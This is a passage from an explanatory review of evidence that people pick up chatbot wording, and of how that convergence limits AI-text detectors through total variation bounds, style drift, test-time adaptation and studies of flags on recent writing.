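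The gap in similarity also doubled, from 0.03 on the seventh day to 0.06 on the thirtieth, whereas a habit picked up from the chatbot should fade when people stop using it. The increase may be due to the different tasks on the two days or to chance in a small sample. Some students may also have used ChatGPT for the final test, which was a follow-up survey rather than part of the week of laboratory sessions.

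De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and also found a small overall reduction in the variety of meanings. Their additional analyses suggest that this effect on ideas may last after people stop using AI, but neither study shows that people keep using a chatbot's phrasing.

### What people notice in their own writing

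Some people believe they have absorbed chatbot wording. In the May 2026 blog post *Content for Content's Sake*, the programmer Armin Ronacher describes using the word "substrate" in a talk, liking it better than "foundation", and not remembering where it had come from. Ronacher then began to see the word everywhere, including in a coding agent's output, and worries about "starting to write like an LLM" after reading so much AI text.

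To check this, Ronacher took 90 days of coding sessions, picked out words that the agent used unusually often, and looked them up on Google Trends. Searches for all of these words had risen. Ronacher calls the method "not entirely scientific", and people may have been looking up words they had met in AI text. Ronacher also suggests that "substrate" may only have seemed to be everywhere because it had become noticeable.

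Some Twitter replies and Hacker News comments read like AI text to Ronacher even when they came from people Ronacher knew to be real. Forum readers cannot tell whether such people absorbed the style or used a chatbot to write. Those who absorbed it may not know they did. In the Max Planck experiment, most participants adopted the chatbot's words but rarely noticed the pattern in its vocabulary.

### The heaviest users

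People who spend hours a day reading chatbot replies should pick up the most model wording, but none of these studies measures the effect in them separately. The podcast researchers don't know which speakers use chatbots. Blevins studied real conversations but didn't link them to anything the users wrote elsewhere, and the sample excludes conversations of more than ten exchanges. Liu and colleagues gave every student in the ChatGPT group the same five days with it, and the main results of the Max Planck experiment are averages over all participants.

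The 11% increase in words typical of ChatGPT is an average. It could mean that every podcast speaker uses them 11% more, or that one speaker in 18 uses them three times as often and the rest have not changed. A small change in everyone would barely affect how any single forum comment reads, but a large change in a few people could make some members sound like chatbots in much of what they write.

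Heavy chatbot use might also make people less likely to use model wording. The people who were best at spotting AI text in tests by Russell and colleagues all wrote regularly with chatbots, so they knew the telltale words and could avoid them in their own writing.

Anderson and colleagues say that settling the question would require tracking the same speakers' word choice over time, along with how much AI text they encounter and how they use AI. For forums, researchers could recruit members who posted before 2022 and are willing to share their chatbot histories, then have them write new comments under supervision. If the heaviest chatbot users had shifted further towards chatbot wording since their old posts than members who rarely use chatbots, the most likely reason would be that they had absorbed it.

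## What convergence does to detectors

If some people now write more like chatbots, detectors get worse only to the extent that human and AI text as a whole become harder to tell apart. Companies can also train models to write more like people, which could bring the two kinds of text closer together. The statistical distance between them limits how well any detector can work.

### The limit on any detector

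Take any collection of texts, such as all comments containing an em dash. An AI comment has some chance of belonging to that collection, and a human comment has a different chance. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the two chances that any collection can produce:

TV = the largest value of |P(AI text is in A) − P(human text is in A)| over all collections A

It is 0 if people and models produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

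The texts that a detector flags are also a collection. An AI text's chance of being in it is the catch rate t, and a human text's chance is the false positive rate f. Therefore

t − f ≤ TV

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.5, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 51% of AI text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the same limit as an error rate. If half the texts are AI-written, even an ideal detector misclassifies (1 − TV)/2 of all texts, or a quarter when TV is 0.5.

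A detector may not be able to reach the limit. Suppose tidy lists make up 10% of people's comments and 50% of a chatbot's, one-line thanks make up 50% of people's and 10% of the chatbot's, and the rest are alike. The distance is 0.4, and a detector that flags every list achieves it, catching 50% of the chatbot's comments and wrongly flagging 10% of people's. To cut false positives to 1%, the detector would have to flag only one list in ten, and it would catch 5% of the chatbot's comments.

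*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applied this limit to AI detectors and estimated that the distance shrank as language models became more advanced. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) reports those estimates as roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for 300-token passages from GPT-3 models. Ordinary chatbot text has not followed that trend. Because t − f can never exceed the distance, a detector's t − f sets a minimum for the distance. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of AI text with no false positives, so the distance was about 0.97 or more. Instruction tuning probably explains much of the difference.

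A weak detector can establish only a low minimum for the distance. If scores follow bell curves, Fast-DetectGPT's results on GLM-5.2's Reddit comments show that the distance is at least 0.08. Binoculars' results on the same comments raise that minimum to 0.29, and a better detector might raise it further.

The distance also depends on length, because longer texts contain more evidence. The detector in the earlier example, whose word scores differ by 0.15 standard deviations between chatbots and people, needed about 450 words to catch 80% of AI text at a 1% false positive rate. If convergence halved the difference, the detector would need about 1,800 words, and its catch rate for 100-word comments would fall from 20% to 6%. Convergence would therefore affect the detection of short comments long before it affected the detection of essays.

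### Why a few shared words matter little

Early detectors relied heavily on perplexity, so people whose writing resembled a chatbot's in that respect risked being wrongly flagged. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now edited the essays. Another team combined perplexity with several linguistic features to build detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for graduate schools. These detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers.

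Combining features helps a detector even when each one differs only slightly between chatbots and people. Suppose a classifier measures 100 independent features of a post, such as the rate of certain words, sentence length and how the post ends, and chatbots differ from people by 0.3 standard deviations on each. That difference is far too small to classify a post using one feature, but together the features separate the two groups by 0.3 × √100 = 3 standard deviations, which is enough to catch 75% of AI posts at a 1% false positive rate. If people copied chatbots completely on 10 of the features, the other 90 would still separate the groups by 0.3 × √90 = 2.85 standard deviations.

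| Change in people's writing | False positive rate if nobody retrains the detector | Catch rate after retraining, at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% |
| They copy chatbots completely on 10 features | 2.1% | 70% |
| They move a fifth of the way on all 100 features | 4.2% | 53% |
| They copy chatbots completely on 50 features | 20% | 42% |

A slight shift toward chatbot style in every feature of people's writing harms a detector more than the complete adoption of a few words that chatbots favour. The detector wrongly flags more people as a result, unless its developer retrains it on current human writing, in which case it misses more AI text.

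The changes measured in people's unaided speech are far smaller than any in the table. Podcast speakers used words typical of ChatGPT about 11% more than expected. If chatbots use such a word ten times as often as people, an 11% rise closes about 1.2% of the gap. If people moved 1.2% of the way toward chatbots on all 100 features, the old detector's false positive rate would rise from 1% to 1.1%. This is only a rough guide, because real features are not independent and written habits may have changed more than spoken ones.

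### Writers who are closer to chatbots than average

Human writing has no single distribution, so Garland applies the limit to each writer separately. Under this limit, a detector's false positive rate for one person is at least its catch rate minus the distance between that person's writing and AI text. Suppose a forum member has absorbed so much from a chatbot that the distance between their comments and the chatbot's is only 0.3. A detector that catches 90% of the chatbot's comments must then wrongly flag at least 60% of the member's. A better detector cannot avoid this, because the text does not contain the information it would need.

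The same reasoning gives a limit for a whole group. If a share π of writers are within a distance δ of AI text, then

average false positive rate ≥ π × (t − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students are within 0.05 of AI text and the detector catches 80% of AI essays, so it wrongly flags at least 7.5% of human-written essays on average. If a university instead capped the false positive rate at 1% for every student, and the student closest to AI text were 0.05 away, the detector could catch at most 6% of AI essays.

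Garland presents these numbers as illustrations and supports them partly with the 61.3% error rate from 2023. Current detectors' results suggest that such writers are much rarer, at least in long texts. Pangram 4.1's false positive rate in Desai and colleagues' test was at most about 0.03%. With a catch rate of 96.7%, the share of human writing within 0.5 of AI text is at most 0.0003 / (0.967 − 0.5), or about one text in 1,500. Short comments probably include many more close cases, and the test did not examine heavy chatbot users separately.

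### Drift without any chatbots

Human writing can also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a detector trained on old text may mistake the unfamiliar writing for AI text. Ren and colleagues simulated this with older text because they had no recent text that was certain to be human. They treated 2010 as the last year before chatbots spread, and trained a small classifier on 2,500 scientific abstracts from that year and 2,500 AI versions of abstracts. They then tested it on single sentences from later years, all written before ChatGPT.

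The classifier wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 as AI-generated, and 26.6% of those from 2020. The scores it gave to AI sentences stayed fairly stable over the decade, so most of the added errors were misclassified human sentences.

Ren and colleagues also tested a method by Weixin Liang and colleagues that many researchers use to estimate how much of a collection is AI-written. When trained on 2010 text, it classed 2.3% of human sentences from 2010 and 15.1% of those from 2020 as AI-generated. A researcher relying on it would have wrongly reported a surge in AI writing. Studies that estimate the AI share of a forum from old control text could contain the same error on a smaller scale.

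Some of the drift may reflect subject matter, because the mix of fields on the preprint site that supplied the abstracts changed during the decade. Forums have the same problem because their topics and slang change constantly. But the classifier was small, judged one sentence at a time and made many errors even on 2010 text. The simulation shows that drift can nearly double a detector's false positive rate in ten years, not that this has happened to a commercial detector in the four years since ChatGPT's release.

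### Learning from unlabelled posts

Developers can easily retrain a detector on new models' output, because they can generate as much as they want. Recent text known to be human is harder to get, because any post since 2022 may be AI-written. Ren and colleagues know of no solution except paying people to write under conditions that rule out AI use, and they note that paid writing also differs from ordinary writing.

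Their partial remedy is test-time adaptation, in which the detector keeps learning from the texts people submit. They also used it to handle newly released chatbots. To adapt to changes in human writing, the detector trains on fresh AI text that the developers generate and on the submitted texts, a mixture in which nobody knows which texts are human. It has to recognise the known AI examples while labelling as little of the mixture as possible as AI.

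Suppose the mixture contains 300 AI posts and 700 human ones. A classifier that recognises all AI text will flag the 300 AI posts, and any other post it flags is human. Among such classifiers, one that flags the fewest possible posts therefore wrongly flags no human posts. Nobody has to label the posts, and because the 700 human posts are recent, the classifier learns how people write now.

In the simulation, this method recognised 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% from 2020. The rate for a version that also used labelled human text from 2010 fell from 91.1% to 85.9%, so the outdated examples seem to have done some harm.

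The remedy has several limits:

- It flagged about one human sentence in ten throughout, which is far too many for accusing individuals.
- It was worse than the ordinary classifier at catching AI text.
- Half of the texts in the training mixture were AI-written. On a forum where 3% of comments are, the classifier would have far fewer AI posts to learn from.
- It assumes that human and AI text can be separated. If 70 of the 700 human posts were indistinguishable from chatbot posts, a classifier that caught all the AI posts would have to flag those 70 as well.
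- Someone could deliberately submit misleading texts to distort what it learns.

Ren and colleagues did not test what happens when people and models change at the same time, and they doubt that adaptation would hold up over many years of drift.

Ren and colleagues also applied their methods to real abstracts from 2023 and 2025. An ordinary small classifier trained on 2020 text estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as the adaptive method did, while Pangram 3.3.2's estimate was close to the adaptive one. This is encouraging, since drift had inflated the small classifier's estimate but apparently not Pangram's. They conclude that a large, professionally trained detector can counter the effect, at least for now. However, the agreement covers only abstracts, and both methods could share an error that nobody can check. Pangram gave the researchers free use of its detector.

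### Flags on text written since 2022

If people's writing has moved towards AI text, detectors should flag recent human writing more often than older human writing. They do flag recent text more often, but in every case AI use could explain the increase.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* ran Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on published abstracts from four fields. Neither flagged any of the 306 from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Pangram's rate ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Detector scores were higher for abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary, but Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so formal prose alone did not trigger it.

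Chatbot editing is a simpler explanation than a change in theologians' style. When the researchers had a Google model refine the older abstracts, Pangram flagged 64.4% of the results. If about 23% of recent authors had done something similar, that alone would produce the 14.9%. The researchers do not count the flags on recent abstracts as false positives, because they don't know how the authors worked.

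Open detectors give conflicting results. Park and colleagues compared manuscripts that non-native English speakers sent to an editing company in 2018–2022 with those sent in 2023–2025. The table shows the share that each detector flagged. The middle column shows the older manuscripts after human editors had corrected them. (The paper's tables disagree somewhat about the older manuscripts, and these figures all come from the same one.)

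| Detector | 2018–2022, as submitted | 2018–2022, after human editing | 2023–2025, as submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% | 25.8% |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% | 22.1% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| BiScope | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% | 76.6% |

Park and colleagues suggest that recent writing increasingly resembles what the detectors learned to treat as AI text. But MAGE and BiScope flagged fewer recent manuscripts, so the pattern looks more like polishing than a general move towards AI text. For every detector in the table except RADAR, the change over time went in the same direction as the change from human editing. Park and colleagues also found that human editing changed the scores less after 2022, as it would if manuscripts arrived already polished. Many authors may now have a chatbot correct their English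 before they pay an editor. However, the pattern would be the same if authors' own English had become more polished, and the study has no record of who used AI.

A third sign comes from the strongest general models. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged recent news articles that Pangram 4.1 had labelled human at about 50 times the rate it flagged trusted human texts, but that was only four articles. Those four may be AI articles that Pangram missed. Pangram labelled 812 of 1,000 articles human. If the other 188 were AI-written and Pangram catches 96.7% of AI articles, it would have missed about six. Gemini could also have been wrong about all four.

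*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, the only comparable forum study, found the opposite. An old detector trained on GPT-2 text was less likely to flag Reddit posts from 2020 or later than earlier ones, with odds about 19% lower. The detector may have missed posts written with newer chatbots. The later group also includes almost three years of posts from before ChatGPT's release, so the comparison is weak evidence about chatbots' influence.

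### A test that would settle the question

The supervised writing test suggested earlier, which compares heavy chatbot users with people who rarely use chatbots, could settle the question if researchers also ran current detectors on the new posts. Different detectors make different mistakes, so the test should include Pangram, GPTZero and one or two strong general models. Researchers should also match the two groups for age, education, first language and forum experience.

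The texts should include comments of 50 to 150 words as well as longer posts, because convergence would reduce detectors' accuracy on short comments first. They must also include participants' posts from before November 2022. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could arise simply because people who already wrote like chatbots are more inclined to use chatbots.

If heavy users' scores had risen since their old posts and non-users' had not, the heavy users would probably have absorbed chatbot wording. If both groups' scores had risen equally, the cause could be ordinary language change, or chatbot wording that non-users had picked up from other people. If neither group's scores had risen, most flags on recent public text would be correct.

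The test would need about 1,000 texts from each group to distinguish a false positive rate of 0.1% among non-users from 1% among heavy users, and more if the errors clustered among a few writers. Comparing the detectors' underlying scores would reveal smaller shifts. With 200 writers in each group, that comparison would usually detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/200)). Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot every day for several months, or to avoid one, would give stronger evidence, but it would take longer and cost more.

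Nobody appears to have published such a test. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* comes close in one respect, because it randomly assigned people to write essays with or without a model. The unaided essays covered a wide range of meanings, while those by people who relied heavily on the model formed a small, separate cluster. But the study didn't test how heavy users write without a chatbot.

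The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from 50 stories that people wrote in person for Rajendhran and colleagues. The writers were computer scientists, who probably use chatbots more than most people. When Desai and colleagues ran newer detectors on the stories, Pangram 4.1 labelled 48 of them human, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon labelled all 50 human. With two errors in 50, Pangram's true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The AI-generated outlines may also have affected the wording, and there was no comparison group of people who don't use chatbots.
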